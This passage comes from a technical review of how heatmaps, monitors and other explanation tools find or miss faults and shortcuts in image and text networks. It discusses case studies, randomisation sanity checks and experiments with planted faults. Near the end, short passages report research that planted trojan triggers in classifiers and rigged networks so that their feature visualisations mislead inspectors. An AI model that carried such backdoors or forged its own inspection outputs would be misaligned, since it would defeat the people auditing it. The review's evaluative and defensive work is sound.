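ThirdEye's lead over SelfOracle was largest on defective networks, as one would expect from a monitor that uses the network's internals. SelfOracle monitors the camera image, which on a sunny road looks normal until the car is already leaving the lane. In milder weather, SelfOracle detected slightly more failures than ThirdEye.

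False alarms are a serious weakness of ThirdEye, since on average more than half of its alarms were wrong. The 5% false-alarm rate that Stocco and colleagues mention is the setting they chose for normal driving, not a measured result. With one decision per second, even that rate would mean about three false alarms a minute, and a driver would soon ignore them.

They also contradict themselves about where they counted false alarms. Their definition refers to normal drives, but when discussing the results they say they measured precision in abnormal conditions. The difference matters because a defective network may have erratic heatmaps for the whole drive. An alarm that sounds almost constantly would catch every failure, and counting false alarms only in normal drives wouldn't reveal the problem.

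### Scoring tools by the failures they find

These weaknesses are visible because anyone can check the output of XMutant and ThirdEye against what happened: whether the car left the road, and whether the alarm came before or after it did. Conclusions from visual inspection can't be checked this way when nobody knows the true cause of an error, and different explanations often point to different causes.

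Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella measured this disagreement in *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours* (2023), using 250 misclassified images of the digit 5 and 250 misclassified film reviews. They compared two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and LIME, with feature maps, which sort inputs by expert-chosen properties such as the slant of a digit or the number of negative words. For each technique, they grouped failures with similar explanations, then measured how similar the groupings were. Their similarity measure is 1 if every group from one technique fits entirely inside a group from the other. It averaged about 0.65 between feature maps and the two attribution methods. A group of 100 failures would score about 0.65 if the other technique put 77 of them in one group and 23 in another.

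Feature maps and attribution methods will naturally disagree to some extent, because a feature map describes the input while an attribution method is supposed to describe what the network did with it. But an engineer who wants to know why the network failed still has to choose between them. Zohdinasab and colleagues collected 48 questionnaires from software engineering researchers, who marked the explanations that seemed to give a plausible reason for each error. The questionnaires didn't measure whether the explanations were faithful to the network. The researchers chose none of the explanations in 28% of all answers and in 37% of those for digits. Integrated Gradients was the most popular technique, with 30% for digits and 66% for reviews.

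*Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems* (Zarei, Jutras and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the research organisation MITRE that combines both kinds of output. An image generator, guided by the errors of an object detector, painted new surroundings around a vehicle. The detector failed on 6.58% of the generated images, a figure that a program can compute. The language model GPT-4o then used Grad-CAM heatmaps to write captions suggesting why the detector had failed, for instance because its attention was spread across the background. People had to evaluate these captions one at a time, and the captions are no more reliable than the heatmaps they describe, however fluent they are.

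Researchers can also compare very different tools by testing them on the same set of failures. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compared monitors based on a network's uncertainty with two baselines, ThirdEye and SelfOracle. Researchers could use the same kind of test for monitors that check for named concepts at runtime, which a later section covers.

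A good score doesn't prove that the heatmaps are faithful. SmoothGrad estimates how the output responds to small changes, which is the information a program needs to find a change that causes an error. But SmoothGrad's scores could still mislead an engineer, as the smoke alarm's zero gradients did. Stocco and colleagues didn't test whether a simpler signal, such as the change between successive camera images or steering commands, would predict failures as well as ThirdEye does. The comparison of HUDD with plain image features suggests that this is worth testing.

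For a safety case, a heatmap-guided search is more useful when it finds failures, because an engineer can rerun a road on which the car crashed and confirm the result without trusting the heatmap. A search that finds no failures provides weaker evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the same search has found known faults in similar networks.

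## Case reports of hidden faults found by inspection

A network that relies on a shortcut answers correctly as long as the shortcut is present, so methods that sort failures, such as HUDD, have no failures to analyze. Researchers have found several such faults by looking at explanations of correct answers. They often call these faults Clever Hans effects, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

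### The horse classifier

The best-known case comes from *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), which compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a popular benchmark of 9,963 photographs. A Fisher vector classifier is an older type of model that computes statistics of small image patches and passes them to a linear classifier. The two models were almost equal on horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

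Their heatmaps were computed with layer-wise relevance propagation. The network's highlighted the horse, while the other highlighted the bottom left corner of the picture, which contained a small copyright tag.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found such tags on about a fifth of the horse images. The tags appeared in both the training and test images, so a classifier that relied on them could still score well on the test. To confirm that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, they cut it out of horse pictures. This weakened that classifier's decision considerably but left the network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from car to horse.

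The design of the Fisher vector classifier probably contributed to the fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues explain in their supplement that the method computes separate statistics for several parts of the image, so the linear classifier can give a large weight to something that always appears in the same corner.

Neither study measured accuracy on new horse photographs, so failure outside the benchmark is a prediction. The tag also can't explain the whole score, because four fifths of the horse images don't have one. Many of those show riding competitions, and the classifier used the hurdles as evidence of a horse.

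### Clustering the heatmaps of correct answers

Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). Like HUDD, it clusters heatmaps, but it uses all the images of a class, including those the model classifies correctly. SpRAy computes the heatmaps, shrinks them to a common size and links those that are similar. It then computes the eigenvalues of a matrix of these links. If the heatmaps formed four completely separate groups, four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the analyst looks for a jump in the sorted eigenvalues. For example, the values 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.35 would suggest four groups.

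For the horse images, SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders, tags on upright pictures, tags on wide pictures, and hurdles with other riding equipment.

SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network, whose heatmaps had seemed sound. The network accepts only square images, so software had padded other pictures by repeating their edge pixels. In aeroplane pictures this padding is mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

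People had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. In 2015, Bach and colleagues even listed aeroplanes among the classes for which the network relied least on the surroundings. Normal-looking heatmaps are therefore weak evidence that a network has no shortcut, even when experts in the method have examined them.

### Chest X-rays and the letters in the corner

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). Their positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from publications and websites, and their negative images from a collection of more than 112,000 at a single US institution. Any visible difference between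 the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.

The networks did well on held-out images from these sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the other collection. DeGrave and colleagues checked other possible reasons for the drop, but it persisted with simpler models and when they counted X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

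They turned to heatmaps after measuring this drop. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted image edges, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body. The markers differed in style between the positive and negative collections.

DeGrave and colleagues found support for this suspicion by swapping the markers in one pair of X-rays. The marker from the positive image raised the log-odds of COVID-19 in the negative one by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The opposite swap lowered the log-odds of the positive image by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that only four of these had a larger effect than the marker on the negative image, and none did on the positive image. In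 a similar test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the predicted odds.

A similar fault can be present in a medical network before anyone trains it to detect COVID-19. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a network already trained on medical images and their captions. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It classified every test image from the US institution correctly but gave false positives for 10 of the 25 negative images from the online collection. An explanation method for pairs of images showed that PubMedCLIP treated two positive X-rays as similar because both had text on them.

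Kauffmann and colleagues tested how text in images affects CLIP, the general-purpose network from which PubMedCLIP was developed. Adding a logo to every picture in a truck classification task lowered its accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. When they removed the internal feature maps that responded most to text, accuracy on the pictures with logos returned to 85.0%.

### Inspection in factories

Defects are rare and varied, so factories often train inspection software only on pictures of good products and have it flag anything unusual. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector of this kind, D2Neighbors, on MVTec-AD, a public collection of product images. D2Neighbors, which isn't a neural network, compares a new image with each training image pixel by pixel and gives it a high anomaly score if even the closest training images differ greatly from it.

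The detector had an average F1 score of 0.92 out of 1 on bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found. Heatmaps mostly highlighted the defects, but they also showed that a noticeable part of the detector's output came from the background.

To explain that part, the researchers split the score by spatial frequency, that is, into coarse and fine patterns. This is possible because the squared distance is the same whether one adds it up over pixels or over patterns:

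$$\|x-u\|^2=\sum_i (x_i-u_i)^2=\sum_k \left(v_k^\top(x-u)\right)^2$$

Here i indexes the pixels, and the vₖ are wave-like patterns of unit length, at right angles to one another. Suppose a two-pixel image differs from the training image by 3 in one pixel and 1 in the other. The squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. The coarse pattern, in which both pixels change together, contributes (3 + 1)²/2 = 8, and the fine pattern, in which they change in opposite directions, contributes (3 − 1)²/2 = 2.

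The unexplained background contributions came mostly from the finest patterns. This suggested a specific test: remove fine detail without touching the defects. Kauffmann and colleagues did so by changing the software that shrinks the photographs to a method that smooths them, as an ordinary update might do. The share of defective products that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the image quality had improved. Adding a blur at the detector's input largely solved the problem:

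| Detector | F1, original resizing | F1, new resizing |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

PatchCore is a more sophisticated detector that uses features from a neural network, so the weakness isn't limited to pixel comparison. But the deployment was simulated, and the loss may be partly due to calibration. Smoothing lowers the anomaly scores, so a factory that reset its alarm threshold after the update might catch some of the missed defects.

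*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared detectors' heatmaps with the marked positions of defects. Every detector studied reached some correct answers for the wrong reasons, and those reasons differed between detectors. Combining several detectors reduced the problem.

A less convincing case comes from the car parts manufacturer Faurecia. *Deep Learning Model Explainability for Inspection Accuracy Improvement in the Automotive Industry* (El Houd, El Hachem and Painvin, 2021) describes networks that inspect four exhaust-system welds that the leak test doesn't cover. When a network passed a defective weld as good, a Grad-CAM map highlighted the wrong region. El Houd and colleagues concluded that this region had caused the error, but they didn't cover or alter it to check.

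El Houd and colleagues then calculated what share of each heatmap was red and gave this number, together with the network's two class scores, to a second classifier. Accuracy had ranged from 57.5% to 97.5%, depending on the weld. With the best-performing type of second classifier, it ranged from 98.1% to 99.3%. How much the heatmaps contributed is unclear, because the second classifier wasn't tested on the class scores alone. The old system chose the class with the higher score, and a better rule for using the same scores might have produced much of the gain. The network was also unchanged, so it could still be relying on the wrong region.

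Similar reports exist in other fields. Some networks that appeared to predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein had largely memorised the drug molecules, according to *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design*. The January 2026 review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists shortcuts such as hospital identifiers, patterns in language model prompts and noise from particular sensors.

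### Why a heatmap can't label a fault

In all these cases, somebody had to recognise that the highlighted feature was irrelevant. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that no improvement in the heatmaps would remove this need. A faithful heatmap of a COVID-19 network shows the use of a laterality marker in the same way as the use of a cloudy area in the lung. To know that one is a fault and the other a sign of disease, a person needs to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

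More test data may not distinguish a network that reads the patient's position from one that reads the lungs. If sick patients were positioned differently from healthy ones in every hospital that supplies images, both networks would give the same answers on all the available data. Adding another hospital would help only if the link between position and disease were absent there. To tell the networks apart, Oh and Jin suggest adding signs of disease to an image without changing the position, or finding a ward that positions every patient the same way.

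They are mainly concerned with scientific discovery, and they further argue that even a network that is right on every possible input might work quite differently from the disease it detects, so a faithful explanation of the network wouldn't establish how the disease works. That matters less for certification, because an authority needs correct outputs, not a theory of the disease. The positioning example matters more, since a hospital may change how it positions patients after the network has been approved.

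### Validation or explanation

In medicine, these cases are part of a dispute over whether regulators should require explanations. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued against such a requirement in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A heatmap may show a doctor which part of an image a network relied on, but not whether the network interpreted it correctly, and the doctor may assume that it did. They recommended thorough validation inside and outside the hospital as a more direct way to establish that a system is safe. DeGrave and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite, calling explainable AI a "prerequisite" for clinical use.

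The X-ray study partly supports both positions. Testing at other hospitals, as Ghassemi and her colleagues would have advised, revealed the loss of performance before anyone had looked at a heatmap. But such tests don't identify the cause, and they can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, it can inflate the external test result.

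Explanations are useful here because they help validators decide what to test. The heatmaps suggested swapping the markers, and the frequency analysis suggested changing the resizing software. Both changes then provided evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the explanations. The objection to using heatmaps at the bedside doesn't rule out this use, because developers examine many images and can run experiments, while a doctor has one patient and little time.

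But simpler checks might have raised the same suspicions. DeGrave and colleagues also averaged all the images in each collection, and the averages showed the differences in the markers. Kauffmann and colleagues could see the false positives by calculating accuracy separately for each source. They point out that this requires a record of each image's source, which their explanation method does not need.

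### Repairing a shortcut

A shortcut still has to be removed after it is found. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five ways of correcting image classifiers under difficult but realistic conditions, with little data and a shortcut present in nearly all of it, including the validation images used to choose settings.

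Two of the methods don't use explanations. Group DRO trains the network to reduce its error on whichever group of images it handles worst, such as horses without a tag. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, on a small set in which all the groups are equally common. The other three methods build on explanation techniques. Two of these look for a direction in the network's activations that represents the shortcut, then either remove that direction or penalise the network for responding to it. The third, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), creates altered images that would change the network's decision and adds them to the training data.

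The explanation-based methods generally did better, and CFKD improved performance on new data most consistently. Bender was lead author on the paper that introduced CFKD, so a comparison by another group would be valuable.

All the methods except CFKD need to know which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried these methods both with the true labels and with labels obtained through SpRAy. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut. Having so few images without the shortcut also made it hard to choose between repaired networks. If the validation set contains only five horses without a tag, a single error changes the accuracy for that group by 20 percentage points.

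### Missing failures

Researchers have much more reason to publish the discovery of a striking shortcut than heatmaps that revealed nothing. Suppose engineers inspect 1,000 networks, 100 of which rely on a shortcut, and find the shortcut in ten of those 100. The literature could then contain reports of the ten discoveries and none of the 90 misses. The aeroplane padding is a rare published example of a miss, and it became known only because the same researchers later found the fault with another tool.

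False alarms are just as hard to count. DeGrave and colleagues ran swap tests for the markers and the shoulders, but their suspicions about the diaphragm and the outline of the heart remained unconfirmed. An engineer who investigates a highlighted region and finds that it doesn't matter will probably move on without reporting it. Other engineers may also find fewer faults than these reports suggest. Montavon, Müller and Samek co-wrote the 2015 and 2019 studies of the horse classifier and the 2024 study of factory inspection. All three studies used layer-wise relevance propagation, which they helped to develop and know how to use well.

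Case reports show that inspection can expose a serious fault in a network that scores well on tests, but not how often it does. To estimate a detection rate, researchers have to know in advance which networks are faulty. They can arrange this by planting shortcuts in some of the networks.

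## Experiments with planted faults and randomised networks

Researchers can build a network for which they know in advance what an explanation should reveal. They can replace its weights with random numbers, so that a meaningful-looking explanation can't reflect anything the network learned. They can also train it on altered data to make it rely on a shortcut they chose, then score a tool on whether it exposes that shortcut.

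### Destroying what the network learned

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced two randomisation tests. In the parameter test, they computed heatmaps for a trained network, then replaced its weights with random values layer by layer, from output to input, recomputing the maps as they went. In the data test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, although it could only guess on new images, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps barely change in either test, they can't be showing what the original network learned. The networks tested included Inception v3, a large image classifier, and small networks that classify digits and clothing.

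| Method | Maps after the weights became random | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Pass |
| Guided Backprop | Stayed the same | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Stayed the same | Fail |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Signs changed, outlines remained | Mixed |

Guided Backprop computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the layers. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map. Given a photograph of a bird, either method would produce a neat outline of the bird even if the network had learned nothing about birds.

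The results are mixed because Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, and Integrated Gradients does something similar. For example, four pixels might have values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where the last two belong to a white digit on a black background. With gradients of 0.3, −0.8, 0.5 and −0.4, the scores are 0, 0, 0.5 and −0.4. With random gradients of −0.6, 0.2, −0.7 and 0.3, they are 0, 0, −0.7 and 0.3. The signs have flipped, but the digit stands out both times because the background pixels still score 0.

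Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no training and no network. The maps that failed the tests looked very similar to the filter's output. People easily accept such a picture as an explanation because it highlights the edges of an object, which is where they would look themselves.

Grad-CAM's pass is less secure than it appears from the table. On structural similarity (SSIM), one of the study's measures, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. A pass also shows only that a map depends on the weights, and such a map can still highlight the wrong pixels.

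### How to score the test

Later researchers found that the verdicts depend on details of the procedure. Integrated Gradients, for example, passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reported that the verdicts also depend on the task. When a picture contains one object on a plain background, a map has little else to highlight, whether the network is trained or not. The study instead used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, ordinary gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant object and produced visibly different maps for a random network.

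In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that explanations should depend on the weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomised. This ranking conflicts with occlusion tests, in which researchers cover highlighted regions and measure how the output responds. Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do badly under randomisation but clearly outperform the gradient and Integrated Gradients in occlusion tests.

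One reason is that the usual score rewards noise. SSIM compares matching patches of two maps, A and B. It multiplies a factor for how close their average values are by a factor for how well their patterns match:

$$\text{pattern match} = \frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

Here var is the variance of the values in a patch, cov is the covariance of the two patches, and c is a constant. If both variances are 1 and c is 0.01, this factor is 1 for identical maps and about 0.005 for unrelated ones. A method that produced new random noise each time would therefore appear very sensitive to the weights. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps to explain their good results.

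Randomising a network from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact for much of the test. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, later layers can't either, so a faithful saliency map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Some networks also hardly change when a layer is randomised. ResNet-34 has connections that carry signals past each group of layers, and its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones after Binder and colleagues randomised a layer.

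That argument no longer applies once every layer is random, and Guided Backprop's maps stayed the same even then. Several of these researchers helped to develop LRP, one of the methods the test ranks low, but their point about noise is mathematical and holds regardless. A test team can use randomisation, preferably on images with several objects, to reject a method that ignores the network, but shouldn't use the scores to choose between the remaining methods.

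*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that the parameter test suits any type of explanation for which one can measure similarity. It also describes a complementary test, in which a change designed to leave the model's behaviour the same should also leave the explanation the same.

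### Planting a shortcut

A tool that depends on the weights may still miss a fault. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore trained networks with known shortcuts. The networks estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, assessed X-rays of knees or recognised dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag or vertical stripes to the training images of one class, or blurred the background.

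They then tested whether the network had learned the shortcut. They added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured the fraction that it now assigned to the class with the shortcut. They counted a network as faulty if this fraction was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

| Situation | What they compared | Result for attribution methods |
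|---|---|---|
| The engineer already suspects the signal | Faulty network's map of an image with the signal, and a map of the signal alone | Good for tags and stripes, weaker for blur |
| The engineer has only images without the signal | Maps from faulty and normal networks | No conclusive warning |
| The network is normal | Its maps of images with the signal, and the faulty network's maps | False alarms occur |

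The false alarms are a serious problem because they mean a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the network uses it. Adebayo and colleagues also tested a method that measures how much a named concept affects a class. It found the visible signals when the researchers named those signals in advance. A third type of tool, which lists the training images that most influenced an output, didn't reliably expose unknown signals either. Their experiment with users, which the next section covers, also had discouraging results.

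The missing warning on images without the signal was partly a result of the measurement, even though a map can't highlight a tag that isn't there. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks for each planted signal, using simple computer-generated shapes. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train a classifier to judge whether an explanation came from a faulty network, then tested it on the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

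| Planted signal | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square in a corner | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| Stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 80% | 74% |

Even on images from the affected class that lacked the signal, the classifier scored 84% to 90% using heatmaps. On images without the signal, the maps from faulty and normal networks were highly similar, with an SSIM of about 0.88. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that the explanations contain information about the fault that people often can't see.

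This helps a test team less than it may appear to. The classifier was trained on 140 networks with that particular signal and the correct answer for each, so the signal was unknown only in the sense that nobody had described it. An engineer with one suspicious network has no such training set. A team could build one for a fault it fears, but this would take much more work for realistic images than for simple shapes.

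### Hidden triggers and forged visualisations

A trojan is a planted weakness that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger, such as a small patch, appears in the image. In 2023 Stephen Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans of three types in an image classifier and tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained the triggers. The methods often failed to pick out the trigger. In practice the task is harder, because engineers looking for an unknown trigger have no images that contain it.

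Casper and colleagues also tested feature synthesis methods, which construct images that push the network towards a class. These methods can produce something like the trigger without any example of it, although their success was mixed. They are more promising than heatmaps for rare triggers, because heatmaps can show only what is in images already collected.

Synthesised images can also mislead. Also in 2023, Robert Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that feature visualisations showed arbitrary pictures while the networks still handled ordinary photographs normally. This is possible because synthesised images look unlike photographs, so a network can contain a circuit that responds only to synthesised images. They also found that unaltered networks process visualisations very differently from photographs. Such manipulation is unlikely to happen by accident, but a certifier can't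 treat a supplier's visualisations as proof of what a unit does in normal operation.

### An accurate network with one heatmap for every wafer

A suitable control can expose some failures without a planted fault. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) examined networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. The benchmark has 172,950 labelled wafer maps in nine classes, such as a ring at the edge, a scratch or no defect. Two convolutional networks, ResNet18 with added attention modules and DenseNet121, reached about 90% accuracy averaged over the classes.

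ResNet18's Grad-CAM maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for every wafer. Engineers usually lay a semi-transparent heatmap over the picture, which hid the problem here because the wafer showed through and made the maps look different. DenseNet121's maps were also largely independent of the input, but their blob was in another corner. For both networks, the correlation between the heatmap and the position of the defects was close to zero.

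Grad-CAM's maps therefore differed between the networks but hardly between the wafers. A parameter test could pass such maps, since it checks only whether they change with the weights. They could even score well on stability, because a map that ignores the image does not change when the image does. When Jia and colleagues slightly rotated or shifted the wafer images or added noise to them, DenseNet121's maps had the highest median stability, at about 0.99.

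Jia and colleagues tested the heatmap's faithfulness by setting pixels to zero, highest-scoring first, and tracking the probability of the predicted class. The area under the resulting curve is small if the highest-scoring pixels matter most. They compared the heatmap's order with a random order and with the order given by RISE, which scores pixels by running the network on 4,000 randomly masked copies of the image. They repeated the test with blurred pixels instead of zeros.

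| Network and method | Heatmap order | Random order | RISE order | Heatmap order, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

Grad-CAM did about as well as choosing pixels at random. The low scores for RISE show that the networks relied on particular pixels, which Grad-CAM failed to find. Attention rollout combines the attention scores from all the layers of ViT-Tiny, a transformer. The resulting maps were much more faithful than Grad-CAM's by this measure, although ViT-Tiny was less accurate than the other two networks.

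The ranking doesn't carry over to other conditions. With blurring, ViT-Tiny's heatmap had the worst score of the three. Jia and colleagues argue that zero is the natural replacement for wafers because it stands for background, while blurring may leave part of a defect visible. On the MVTec-AD product photographs, Grad-CAM beat RISE for ResNet18 (0.413 against 0.886). An engineer therefore can't rely on a published ranking and has to repeat the comparison with their own network, images and replacement values. Comparing the raw maps of a few dozen different inputs takes minutes and would have exposed ResNet18's constant blob.

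### A shortcut in the file format

Controls also changed the conclusions of *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detector for AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews. On products it hadn't seen in training, the detector's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.9999 out of 1. But the genuine photographs were in WebP format and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, because the detector had mostly learned to recognise file formats.

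Kuturin and colleagues first tried converting the generated training images to WebP too. The score on converted test images rose to 0.9976, but the detector caught only 24.7% of generated images in their original format. It had learned to recognise the researchers' own conversion, which differed from the one the genuine photographs had gone through. The second repair, which gave both classes the same final conversion and made one other change, worked much better. The researchers trained the detector three times with each of the four combinations of these changes and found that the shared conversion accounted for the whole gain.

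Researchers exposed these faults by changing the files, not by using heatmaps. Compression leaves traces across the whole image, so a heatmap may have no region to highlight. Attribution methods struggled with background blur in 2022, which leaves much the same kind of traces.

Kuturin and colleagues then tested the detector's heatmaps by deleting the highlighted regions. A method passed only if this changed the detector's score more than deleting regions chosen without using the detector, such as random patches or the centre of the picture. For the detector after the first repair, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as genuine, no method did better than random. For the final detector, 12 of 17 methods passed on edited photographs and eight on fully generated ones. No version of Grad-CAM showed an advantage over the controls on either type of image. Kuturin and colleagues stress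 that passing is only a minimum requirement, because it shows only that a map did better than a control that doesn't use the detector.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The software had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

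*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the term "dead salmon" to any tool that returns an explanation for a network known to contain no relevant mechanism. It collects cases in which heatmaps, probes, sparse autoencoders and methods that search for the circuit behind a behaviour produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

The paper also proposes a test. An engineer applies the same tool to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and calculates

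$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

T_obs is the tool's score on the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and T_b is its score on copy b. If seven of 100 copies match or beat the trained network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A result below that threshold requires at least 20 copies, because the smallest possible p is 1/20 with 19 copies and 1/21 with 20.

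Experiments with language models show how much it matters to compare a network with randomised copies of itself. Probes trained to predict whether a film review was positive or negative did far better than chance on every layer of BERT, but on no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 randomised copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers gave better results than the copies.

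In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the internal representations of Pythia-160m, another small model. Using only the model's initial word representations, they explained about 45% of the variation. When random layers processed these representations, the figure fell to about 38%. The probes did better with the trained layers than with the random ones, so this model had learned something about geography beyond what its word representations contained.

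Despite this comparison, the other layers may still contain the information. A random network can pass on much of the information in its input, and a probe can read it from the network's activations. Likewise, if a probe detects pedestrians in a driving network with high accuracy, this may show only that the pedestrians are visible in the picture.

### When several explanations fit

Randomised copies of a network can expose explanations that would fit any network, but they don't help to choose between explanations that fit the trained network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that keeps only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that keeps only B.

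To compare such candidates, the paper treats an explanation e as a simple model that answers questions q about the network, and measures its average error:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Here μ is the chosen mix of questions, q(𝔠) is the network's true answer, S_e(q) is the answer the explanation predicts, and D measures the difference between the two answers. If the only question is what the network outputs for each X, the explanations "A", "B" and "A and B" all have zero error. Preferring the shortest explanation still leaves a tie between "A" and "B", because they are equally short.

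An engineer can distinguish between the explanations by setting A and B separately. If the engineer sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that keeps only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that keeps only A, which leaves the one that keeps both.

Suppose A and B both respond to the approach lights in runway images. An engineer who found and removed only A would not have repaired the shortcut, because the network would still detect the lights through B. Two interventions are enough to separate the candidates here, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will do so.

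The paper recommends that researchers report an explanation as they would a statistical estimate, with its uncertainty, the alternatives they tested and any other explanations that fit equally well. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. The exemption is sensible for debugging but shouldn't extend to a safety case. A later section covers the mathematical limits that researchers have proved for attribution methods.

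### Treating an explanation as a hypothesis

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the step from suspecting a shortcut to testing for it in networks that classify text. In one task, the network decides whether one sentence contradicts another. Sentences with the word "never" are more often contradictions in the training data (odds ratio 2.86). This makes the word a possible shortcut, but the data alone can't show whether a network uses it.

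UNMASK starts with a language model that reads unlabelled training examples and proposes patterns, each in the form of a short program that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. The system next looks at examples where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong, and checks whether the network predicts that label unusually often. For the remaining patterns, a language model edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning that determines the label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The system then measures

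$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_{\text{original}})$$

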